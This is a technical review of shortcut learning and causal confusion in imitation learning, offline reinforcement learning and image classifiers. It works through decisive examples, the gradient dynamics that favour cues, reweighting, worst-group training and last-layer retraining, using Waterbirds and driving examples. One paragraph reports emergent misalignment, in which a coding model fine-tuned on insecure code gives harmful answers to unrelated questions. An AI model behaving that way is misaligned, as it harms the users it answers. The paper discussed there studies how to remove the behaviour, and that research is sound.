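# Long-tailed training data and shortcut learning in imitation and offline learning

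## What makes a rare example decisive, and how an average hides it

Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning train a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A policy is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes. A driving policy, for instance, takes in a camera image and the car's speed and outputs steering, throttle and brake. Recordings are often plentiful, and training on them doesn't risk a crash. But the policy can learn only from what the recordings contain, and ordinary training samples each kind of situation as often as it occurs in them.

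The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats the problem as supervised learning: predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write it as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

sum over i of ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

where oᵢ is the observation at recorded moment i, aᵢ is what the expert did, π is the policy and ℓ measures how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one. (Their own version also feeds the policy a navigation command, such as "take the next right".) Every recorded moment counts equally in this sum, and no term in it concerns the expert's reasons.

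Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded transitions, each made up of a state, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state. The policy is meant to collect as much reward as possible over time. It need not copy the recorded behaviour, but it must be learned from this fixed data, with no new interaction.

### The traffic light and the brake lights

Suppose a car learns to handle junctions from recordings of a good driver. In the camera images, a red traffic light and lit brake lights on the car ahead are both correlated with the driver stopping. The traffic light is the relevant feature, meaning that it determines the right action. The brake lights are a cue, meaning that they accompany the right action in most of the data but do not determine it.

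In ordinary traffic, the light turns red and the car in front brakes, so either the red light or the brake lights are enough to predict a stop. A recording of this kind is an aligned example, because the brake lights, which are the cue, give the right answer. Occasionally the car reaches a red light with no car ahead. The driver in the recording stops, but a rule based on brake lights predicts "go". This is a decisive example, because the cue gives the wrong answer and only the relevant feature, the red light, gives the right one. The decisive share is the fraction of the training data made up of decisive examples.

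The junction is a small grid world from *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023). Real brake lights would make the example less clear because they are a good reason to slow down, so the grid world instead uses a tile in the corner of the image that turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front stands still. A policy that follows the tile acts optimally on 98 per cent of the paper's data points.

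A policy that has learned to obey the brake lights has learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on the cue and fails when the cue and the relevant feature disagree. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder test conditions. The paper brings together problems that researchers had known for years under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In one of its examples, a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the classifier predicted well until it was given scans from new hospitals.

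Researchers who work on policies usually use the term causal confusion for mistaking a correlate of the expert's action, or of the reward, for its cause. Gupta and colleagues describe an agent that observes two events, X and Y, whenever it receives a reward. The reward depends only on Y, but the agent attributes it to both. This causes problems when one event occurs without the other.

### Two things called a long tail

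In long-tailed data, most examples come from a few kinds of case, and each of the many other kinds has few examples. Driving is the standard illustration. Codevilla and colleagues describe it as a few simple behaviours plus a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. "Long-tailed data" can refer to two different situations, which people often conflate.

A dataset can have too few examples of some kinds of task. The recordings might include thousands of ordinary junctions but only six level crossings. If the trained car handles level crossings badly, the likely reason is that six examples were too few to learn from, and the car need not have relied on a cue. A dataset can also have too few cases in which the cue and the relevant feature disagree, even within the most common task. In nearly all of the thousands of recorded junctions, the brake lights and the traffic light indicate the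 same action.

An example can be rare without being decisive. A stop at a red light behind a fire engine in a snowstorm may occur only once in the dataset, but the fire engine's brake lights are on too. A car that responds only to the brake lights ahead would still stop correctly, so training on this example does nothing to discourage that shortcut.

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, drew a closely related distinction for image classifiers, between rare classes and rare attributes within a class. They split the probability that an image belongs to class k into three factors:

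p(k | c, a) = [ p(c | k) / p(c) ] × [ p(a | k, c) / p(a | c) ] × p(k)

Here c stands for the features that make the object what it is, and a for everything else, such as background, colour or lighting. The last factor, p(k), is how common the class is. The cue enters through the middle factor, which is a ratio. Tractors usually appear in fields, so for a wheeled object the ratio for "field" and "tractor" is far above one, and a model is liable to mistake a harvester photographed in a field for a tractor. Making the classes equally frequent changes p(k) but not that ratio. Similarly, if an engineer balanced the junction data to hold as many stops as goes, the brake lights would predict the driver's action about as well as before.

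Experiments by Tang and colleagues support this, though not conclusively. They trained models on 114 images per class and tested them on images balanced by both class and attribute. An ordinary classifier scored 41.73 per cent, and two standard class-rebalancing methods scored 41.59 and 41.70. This is roughly what one would expect, since the classes were already balanced, although a few other rebalancing methods gained about a point. Models trained on data skewed in both class and attribute provide stronger evidence. The ordinary classifier scored 42.52 per cent on a test set with equal classes but 34.75 on one that also balanced the attributes, and every other method they tried dropped too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same kind of test. However, the attributes in the main benchmark were clusters of similar images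 found by an algorithm, and a rare cluster is not necessarily a decisive one. Some of the drop may be due to a lack of data.

### A decisive share of zero, and a small one

If the recorded driver never arrived first at a red light, the brake-light rule and the traffic-light rule give the same action in every recording. The share of decisive examples is zero, so the data fit both rules equally well.

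Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to chance when position no longer went with shape, because it had learned to classify objects by position. Position and shape both gave the right answer on every training image, and would do so on any test set drawn from the same source. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. When the data contain no decisive examples, more recordings of the same kind will not settle which rule a network learns. That depends on the architecture and other assumptions built into the training.

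When the decisive share is small but above zero, the data contain the information needed to reject the shortcut, but training may not use it. If 2 per cent of 100,000 recordings are decisive, the brake-light rule gives the wrong answer in 2,000 of them. Ordinary training draws every stored example with equal probability, which preserves the skew, so a batch of 100 contains two decisive examples on average. Gradient descent tends to learn the brake-light cue first, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the rare cases may begin to influence training only when the loss on the common ones is already close to zero.

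The obvious response is to reweight or resample the data, so that chosen examples count for more in the loss or appear more often in training. The standard weight for a kind of case is its frequency in the test of interest divided by its frequency in training. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2025) uses this weight to correct for rare classes, and the same formula applies here. To train as if half of all junctions were decisive, each decisive example gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25 and each aligned one gets 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, so a decisive example counts 49 times as much as an aligned one.

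Giving decisive examples more weight requires knowing which ones they are, and Gupta and colleagues point out that practitioners often do not know the source of the confusion in advance. The number of decisive examples also matters, not just their share of the data. If they make up two per cent of 500 recordings, there are only ten, and heavy weighting just trains the policy on the same ten scenes repeatedly. Weighting cannot help if the data contains no decisive examples.

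### The arithmetic of an average

Accuracy on any test set is a weighted sum over the kinds of case in it:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where wₖ is the fraction of the test made up of kind k and aₖ is the policy's accuracy on that kind. A natural test set has the same mix of cases as the training data. A balanced test set gives every kind equal weight, however rare it is in training.

If 98 per cent of cases are aligned and 2 per cent are decisive, a policy that follows the brake lights is right on every aligned case and wrong on every decisive one. A policy that follows the traffic light but makes occasional mistakes is right on 97 per cent of each kind.

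| Policy | Aligned cases | Decisive cases | Natural test (98:2) | Balanced test (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100% | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| Careful | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The shortcut ranks first on the natural test. A shortcut that fails only on decisive cases will beat a careful policy there whenever the share of decisive cases is smaller than the careful policy's error rate, which is 3 per cent here. That condition is easy to meet, because real policies make mistakes and decisive cases can be very rare.

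Performance on a rare group can have little effect on the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. Average test accuracy was 94.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, which they call worst-group accuracy, was 41.1 per cent. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Raising accuracy from 41.1 to 100 per cent on a group with that share of the images would lift the average by about half a percentage point, which most readers of a results table would miss.

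The formula assumes that the aₖ depend only on the policy and the wₖ only on the test, and some evidence supports this. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested one classifier on several mixes of common and rare classes. When all classes were equally frequent, it scored 68.1 per cent on the common classes, 41.5 on those in between and 14.0 on the rare ones. When the mix was tilted 50 to 1 against the common classes, the scores were 70.9, 41.1 and 13.8. The overall score would differ widely between those tests, almost entirely because of the weights.

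The separation holds only if the kinds are fine enough. If the kinds are "stop" and "go", a test with equal numbers of each looks balanced, but only 2 per cent of its cases may be decisive. The word "uniform" can also mislead, because papers use it in different ways. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) bases its balanced error rate on a uniform distribution over labels, which gives each class equal weight. Gupta and colleagues use "uniformly sampled test set" for one drawn evenly from all episodes, which is a natural test set.

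### Which test to use

A balanced test set does not measure expected performance at natural frequencies, so the shortcut's 50 per cent on that set does not predict how often the car will err on the road. If the road has the same 98 to 2 mix as the recordings, the shortcut makes two errors in a hundred and the careful policy makes three. If all errors are also equally serious, the shortcut is the better policy, and a test at natural frequencies ranks the two correctly.

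Both conditions fail easily. The mix can change, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a recognition model trained in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare, and then used in the mountains, where the reverse is true. Similarly, a car that learned to handle junctions in rush-hour queues will often be first at the light on an empty road at night. If the future mix is known, the average should be weighted by it. If not, accuracy should be reported separately for each kind of case, which a balanced test makes possible. A test that keeps the natural mix has only about 20 decisive cases in 1,000 junctions, too few for a reliable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this problem in another of their datasets by building a test set with enough rare cases to measure each group, then weighting the group results by the training proportions to compute the average.

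Some errors also do more harm than others. Li and Zhang observe that calling a sick patient healthy is far worse than the reverse, and they train with a table that assigns a value to every pairing of true class and decision. In the junction example, suppose a mistake in an aligned case carries a penalty of 1 and a mistake in a decisive case (driving through a red light) carries a penalty of C. Over 100 junctions at natural frequencies, the total penalty averages 2C for the shortcut and 2.94 + 0.06C for the careful policy. The careful policy has the lower total once C exceeds about 1.5, and at C = 100 the totals are 200 for the shortcut and roughly 9 for the careful policy. A high penalty on rare errors can therefore reverse the ranking without any change in how often they occur. An unweighted balanced test ranks the two policies correctly in this case, but calculating the size of the difference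 requires both the penalties and the frequencies.

Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's predictions with the expert's recorded actions, and the next image comes from the recording whatever the policy predicted. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts and its actions affect what happens next. Codevilla and colleagues note that models that score well on recorded data do not necessarily drive well. One reason is that in closed loop a policy's own actions affect how often it meets each situation. A car that overtakes more than the recorded driver did will be the first to arrive at more red lights. Closed-loop testing alone does not solve the averaging problem, however. If test episodes occur at their natural frequencies, a policy that follows the brake lights will still earn a high average reward, so Gupta and colleagues built their junction tests scenario by scenario. They averaged the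 reward over three rare set-ups, such as a red light with nothing in front of the car and the tile unlit, and one common set-up in which the light stays green throughout.

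## Bird photographs in which the background predicts the label

An image classifier minimises the same training loss as a policy trained by behavioural cloning, with photographs in place of observations and labels in place of expert actions. A classifier is easier to study because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

The simplest measured case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for their 2019 paper. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training data, 95 per cent of each type appears on the matching background. The bird is the relevant feature, the background is the cue, and a bird on the wrong background is a decisive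 example.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), although its text pairs the numbers with the groups in reverse order. The two mismatched groups contain 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5 per cent.

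In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on these images in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. A rule based on the background alone would score 95 per cent on average and zero on the worst group, so the network had learned something about birds. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified many new images of the same kind.

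### Why the cue grows first

A logistic regression with two features can show how the background gains so much influence. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The relevant feature has the value C·y in every example. The cue has the value B·y in aligned examples and −B·y in decisive ones, which make up a share e of the data. The scales C and B represent how strongly the relevant feature and the cue register in the input.

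The model multiplies the cue by a weight u and the relevant feature by a weight v, then adds the results. Write p = uB for the cue's contribution to the output and q = vC for the relevant feature's. The margin of an example is the output times the label, which is positive when the answer is right:

aligned margin = q + p

decisive margin = q − p

The logistic loss at margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). An example pushes on the weights with strength g(m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 1/2 at a margin of zero, close to 1 for a badly wrong answer and close to 0 for a confidently right one. Under gradient descent with small steps, the contributions change at these rates:

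rate of p = B² × [ (1 − e)·g(q + p) − e·g(q − p) ]

rate of q = C² × [ (1 − e)·g(q + p) + e·g(q − p) ]

The scales are squared because a larger feature produces a larger gradient on its weight and also multiplies that weight in the output. The first line has a minus sign because decisive examples push the cue's weight down. Every example pushes the relevant feature's weight up.

Both weights start at zero, so every push starts at 1/2. The cue's contribution then grows at B²(1 − 2e)/2 and the relevant feature's at C²/2, which makes the cue faster by a factor of

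(B/C)² × (1 − 2e)

With B = 2C and e = 0.02, the factor is 4 × 0.96 = 3.84. The decisive share has little effect on it at this stage. If the share were 5 per cent, as in Waterbirds, the factor would still be 3.6, and the share would have to reach 37.5 per cent before the relevant feature kept pace.

This toy model is a fair sketch of the real network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a classifier's output on a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the background alone and the bird alone, which is how p and q combine here. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a matching result for very wide networks in a regime where training behaves almost linearly. In their theorem, the cue dominates early training when βs(2α − 1) > βc, where α is the share of aligned examples and βs and βc are the strengths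 of the cue and the relevant feature. Since 2α − 1 equals 1 − 2e, substituting B² for βs and C² for βc gives the condition above. Fazla and Hashemi also used images of landbirds on land to test a ResNet-50 on the bird and the background separately every few epochs. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

### How decisive examples gain influence late in training

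As the aligned examples acquire comfortable margins, they stop pushing. The decisive examples are still wrong, so they go on pushing hard. Stepping the two equations forward numerically, again with B = 2C and e = 0.02, gives these values:

| Aligned margin | Push per aligned example | Push per decisive example | Decisive examples' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 5% |
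| 2 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 48% |

At an aligned margin of about 4.1 the decisive examples supply half of the total. The bracket in the equation for p is then zero, and after that the cue's contribution shrinks. The model still gets every decisive example wrong at this point, because p is about 2.8 and q only about 1.3. They come right when q overtakes p, and by then training has lasted roughly three times as long as it took to reach the turning point. Recovery is slow because the total push has fallen to about a fifteenth of its initial size. (Gupta and colleagues suspected the same delay in offline agents trained on uniformly sampled data.)

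Longer training can therefore help, as it did on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network scored 6.7 per cent on the worst test group after one pass through the data and 60.0 per cent after 300 passes. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, the long-trained network scored only 21.3 per cent. Based on the derivation, this is likely because the penalty keeps the margins small, so the aligned examples keep dominating the gradient.

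In the two-feature model, the network eventually learns the relevant feature if training runs long enough. A network with a hidden layer may not, as LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input is a cue that agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that the network's response to the cue grows exponentially fast from the start. Its response to the relevant feature also grows, but from a much smaller base. Once the aligned examples, where the cue matches the label, have large margins, the gradient shrinks and almost completely suppresses further learning of the relevant feature. If the share of decisive examples, where the cue and label disagree, is small enough (it has to shrink towards zero as the number of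 inputs rises), accuracy tends to 100 per cent on aligned examples and to zero on decisive ones. This happens even with enough data to learn the task if the cue were absent.

When the decisive share is larger and fixed, their simulations behave more like the logistic model: the cue rises, overshoots and falls back, and some neurons then pick up the relevant feature. For an idealised single neuron with decisive share λ, they calculate that the relevant feature recovers at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for a share of 10 per cent and 0.15 for 2 per cent. They regard this part as preliminary evidence, and there is no full proof yet. Together, the 2026 results confirm that models learn cues first and cast doubt on whether longer training will always be enough.

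### Memorising the exceptions

The two-feature model can get a decisive example right only by giving the relevant feature more weight than the cue. A network with enough parameters can also do it by associating the right label with the details unique to each photograph, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind the bird.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether large models do this. They gave decisive examples extra weight throughout, so that each group counted equally in the loss, and varied model size. On the hair-colour photographs, worst-group test error was 25.6 per cent for the smallest network and above 60 per cent for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on features from a fixed network. Its lowest worst-group error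 was 26.6 per cent, with only 90 features, while versions large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4 per cent. Average error, however, fell as the models grew.

Their explanation rests on a known property of logistic regression. When a model can fit all the training data, prolonged gradient descent converges towards the classifier with the largest margin. This is also the classifier with the smallest weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Memorising an example requires larger weights, so this solution tends to memorise as few examples as possible. A rule based on the cue must memorise only the decisive examples, where the cue predicts the wrong label, while a rule based on the relevant feature must memorise every example in which that feature is too noisy to determine the label. Suppose the visible bird were ambiguous in a tenth of the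 Waterbirds images and the background never were. The bird rule would have to memorise about 480 images and the background rule 240, so training would favour the background rule.

Reweighting doesn't change this outcome, because the largest-margin classifier doesn't depend on the examples' weights. Removing aligned examples does, because a network that relies on the relevant feature then has less to memorise. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, keeping 3.4 per cent of the hair-colour data, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent.

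The formal result covers an extreme case, with at most one decisive example in 2,001 and a linear model given unlimited training. In practice engineers stop training earlier, and reweighting then works much better, as the results below show. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) similarly argues that a cue combined with memorisation drives the training loss to zero before the model has learned the more meaningful pattern. In the terms of the derivation, memorising raises the margin of a decisive example without raising q, so the example stops influencing training and the relevant feature gains nothing from it.

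### Why fitting rare examples can still be necessary

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to memorise to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. He counts a label as memorised when the model predicts it correctly after training on the full dataset but would probably get it wrong if that one example were left out.

His argument treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. A few are common, and the rest form a long tail of rare ones. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly affect future accuracy. Others each make up about 1/n of all cases, and there are so many of them that getting them right is worthwhile. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example of each, so it must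 fit them all or lose accuracy. For 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i), about 17 per cent of the examples appear once. Failing to fit them would add about 7 percentage points to the error, in a setting with ten classes where the best achievable error is about 15 per cent.

This result need not contradict the 2020 finding, because the two analyses make different assumptions about how memorising one example affects predictions on similar ones. Feldman assumes that getting one example right helps with others from the same subpopulation. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the details used for memorising are unique to each image, so fitting one waterbird in a forest does not help the model classify another. Feldman also studies average error, to which each rare subpopulation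 adds a little, whereas Sagawa and colleagues study error on the worst group, which can be high even when average error is near-optimal. Memorising a gull among bamboo might help a model classify other gulls among bamboo, but the model might still classify a mallard by its background.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites image and text experiments that support Feldman's theory, but finds it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. Suppressing all memorisation is therefore a poor remedy for a policy that relies on a shortcut, because it might weaken the shortcut but also make the policy forget what it learned from the handful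 of level crossings in the recordings.

### Balancing the groups and training on the worst one

If every training image is labeled with its group, the simplest remedy is to reweight or resample the images until every group counts equally. An engineer could balance a driver's recorded moments in the same way. After balancing, decisive examples make up half of the effective data, so 1 − 2e is zero and the cue gets no initial push.

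Worst-group training replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues' version, group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to them. Unlike fixed weights, these weights can adjust if a group turns out to be harder to fit than its size suggests.

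The method is weak in large networks because it has almost nothing left to minimise once the training loss is near zero in every group. On hair colour, worst-group training with default settings scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds it raised the score from 60.0 to 76.9. Adding a strong penalty on large weights gave 84.6, and stopping after one pass gave 86.0. Both of these settings badly hurt ordinary training but helped worst-group training, because they kept the network from fitting every example and only worst-group training gave priority to the rare group.

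With all three methods tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 per cent for ordinary training, 88.0 for balanced sampling and 91.4 for worst-group training. Balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy there was 66.4 per cent for ordinary training, 64.8 for balanced sampling and 77.7 for worst-group training.

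Worst-group training requires someone to label the group of every training example, but rough labels may be good enough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the hair-colour data with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, the worst of the original groups still scored 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the exact labels and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, says that worst-group training can also overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation to prevent it.

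Balancing classes alone needs no group labels, and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that it can also help the worst group. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so balancing roughly doubles the weight of the 56 waterbirds on land, from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent, even though it leaves the link between bird and background untouched.

### Finding the rare examples without labels

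Two well-known methods find decisive examples automatically by exploiting the fact that models tend to learn the cue first. *Just Train Twice* (2021) first trains an ordinary, regularised model and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model with those examples weighted more heavily. If the first model has learned mainly the cue, most of its mistakes will be on decisive examples.

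*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours examples that are already easy for it, which strengthens its reliance on the cue. The second gives more weight to examples that are relatively difficult for the biased network.

Both depend critically on when the mistakes are collected. The ordinary network on Waterbirds eventually classified every training image correctly, which left no mistakes to collect. Both also depend on the cue being easier to learn than the relevant feature. If the derivation's factor is below one, the early mistakes will not point to decisive examples. Wrongly labelled images are also hard to distinguish from decisive ones, since an early model gets both wrong.

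Fazla and Hashemi's theorem supports the basic idea, since it places the loss of decisive examples above log 2 early in training and that of aligned examples below it. It also shows a limitation, which is that a single loss score mostly reflects whether the background matches and reveals little about how difficult the bird itself is. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train one model to capture the cue and another to capture what the cue leaves unexplained, and score each image on both. An ordinary network trained on the 10 per cent of Waterbirds that their method selected gained 11.33 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

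Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all of these methods described as working "without labels" still use group labels on a validation set to choose their settings. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on each background. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning on a skewed set would probably be harder and noisier.

### Retraining only the last layer

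The remedies so far are based on the assumption that the network has failed to learn the relevant feature properly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on data with the usual 95 per cent match between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on ordinary backgrounds and 93.7 per cent on grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 per cent. The first network had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as it could have, but the background outweighed them in its predictions.

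This suggests a cheap repair. A classifier's last layer is a linear model that weighs up the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept those layers as they were, discarded the last one and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal groups. They compared the result with published figures for other methods, and part of their comparison reads as follows (worst-group accuracy, except in the third column):

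| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds | Hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 98.1% | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning only | 93.3% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Equal-sized groups | training and tuning | not given | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Worst-group training | training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
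| Last-layer retraining | last layer and tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Ordinary training does much better here than the 60.0 per cent reported in 2019, so gains over different baselines are not comparable. Every remedy with a reported average accuracy on Waterbirds also lowers that average by about four or five points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists in linear regression, where relying on a cue can lower the test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data.

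The comparison somewhat favors last-layer retraining, which trains on validation images that most of the other methods use only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set also has a higher share of decisive examples than the training set. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a fifth of their images for validation and split each type of bird in that set evenly between backgrounds, which gives roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has the validation labels should use them for more than tuning.

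The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw Waterbirds. They probably learned bird features there, which would explain how a network trained with no decisive examples could score 94 per cent on grey backgrounds. But networks can also learn the relevant feature without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half, as the cue, and a harder picture in the bottom half, as the relevant feature. When the two agreed in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer could recover the relevant feature almost perfectly. When they always agreed, recovery still worked if the harder picture was a digit or a garment, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

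That pattern fits the theory of LaBonte and Muthukumar quite well. In their simulations, when the decisive share is large enough, separate groups of neurons encode the cue and the relevant feature, so a new last layer can use the feature without the cue. When the share is close to zero, the network hardly learns the relevant feature, and retraining the last layer can't help much. It is still unclear why the method works so well on real data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested one natural explanation, that training collapses the features of each class to a single point and the new layer then finds the classifier with the widest margin. The features did not collapse on held-out images, convergence to the widest margin was extremely slow, and margin size poorly predicted accuracy by group.

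### The same question in fine-tuned language models

Large language models already have many useful features before fine-tuning, so they are well suited to testing whether the relevant feature is present but outweighed. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) used a singular value decomposition to split the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning into components ordered by size, then kept only the largest. Across three models and four classification tasks, this narrowed the gap between groups by up to a factor of five. The largest improvement was on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where accuracy fell by less than two points.

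This result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues that a model can learn the task and the shortcut together, and that an engineer can separate them afterwards without retraining the whole model. It fits less well with the simple picture of a dominant cue, because the shortcut was in the smaller components of the update, possibly because pretraining had already made the relevant feature strong. That would correspond to a large C in the derivation. Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary. When they gave a model only a shortcut to learn, the same truncation just returned it to its behaviour before fine-tuning.

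*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea of a shortcut to emergent misalignment, in which a coding model fine-tuned on insecure code can give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats a broader factor behind the insecure code as the cue, identifies it without labels and blocks the parts of each gradient step that would build new reliance on it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98 per cent of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning gave. If every example in the fine-tuning data contained insecure code, none would be decisive, so reweighting would have done little.

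Adding more decisive examples still helps where they are available, but with a familiar tradeoff. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that models that take both images and text scored 35 to 67 points lower on questions with a misleading cue than on questions without one, and that changing the prompt did not fix this. Fine-tuning on a varied set of questions with misleading cues improved accuracy even on cues that were not in the set. Raising the proportion of these questions in the fine-tuning data improved it further but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

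*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the worst-group measure to agents that choose actions. During reinforcement learning, factual questions came with a particular pair of answer tags and usually called for a web search, while mathematics questions called for running code. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. It used the tags to choose an action, much as an image classifier can use the water behind a bird to choose a label.

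## Driving policies that repeat their previous action

In a recording, a car waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. The driver brakes in every frame before the change and presses the throttle in every frame from then on, so a policy that only repeats the previous action is wrong in just one frame. If the same policy drives the car, it keeps braking after the light turns green, and the car never moves.

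Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* to introduce the "copycat problem". Here the previous action is the cue and the traffic light is the relevant feature. Repeating the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the light changes, which makes that frame the decisive example.

A policy doesn't usually receive its previous action as an input, but it can often infer that action from two successive images or a speed reading, which show whether the car is moving. Engineers have good reason to supply this information, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is going or that a pedestrian has just stepped behind a parked van.

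### How one missed frame becomes a complete failure

When the policy is tested on a recording, the history it sees is always the driver's. A policy that repeats its previous action gets the frame in which the light turns green wrong, but the driver responded correctly, so the next frames show the car moving and repeating the previous action is correct again. When the policy drives, the history results from its own actions. It keeps braking when the light turns green, so the next image shows a stationary car, and it brakes again.

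Suppose the recording has 200 frames and the light turns green in frame 101. The policy makes one error on the recording and 100 errors when it drives. The share of frames in which the cue gives the wrong action rises from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, because each error recreates the situation that caused it.

A policy that has partly learned to respond to the light may not recover either. The recordings contain no car that has been standing at a green light for several seconds, so the policy has no examples of what to do there. Waiting doesn't help much, because a deterministic policy outputs nearly the same action for nearly the same image.

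Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They used the CARLA driving simulator, where the expert is a program, so they could check what the expert would have done in any situation the policy reached. A policy that saw the last few images but no speed reading had a mean squared error of about 0.02 on held-out recordings and 0.40 on its own drives, roughly twenty times as high. With a speed reading, the error rose about eightfold, from 0.014 to 0.11.

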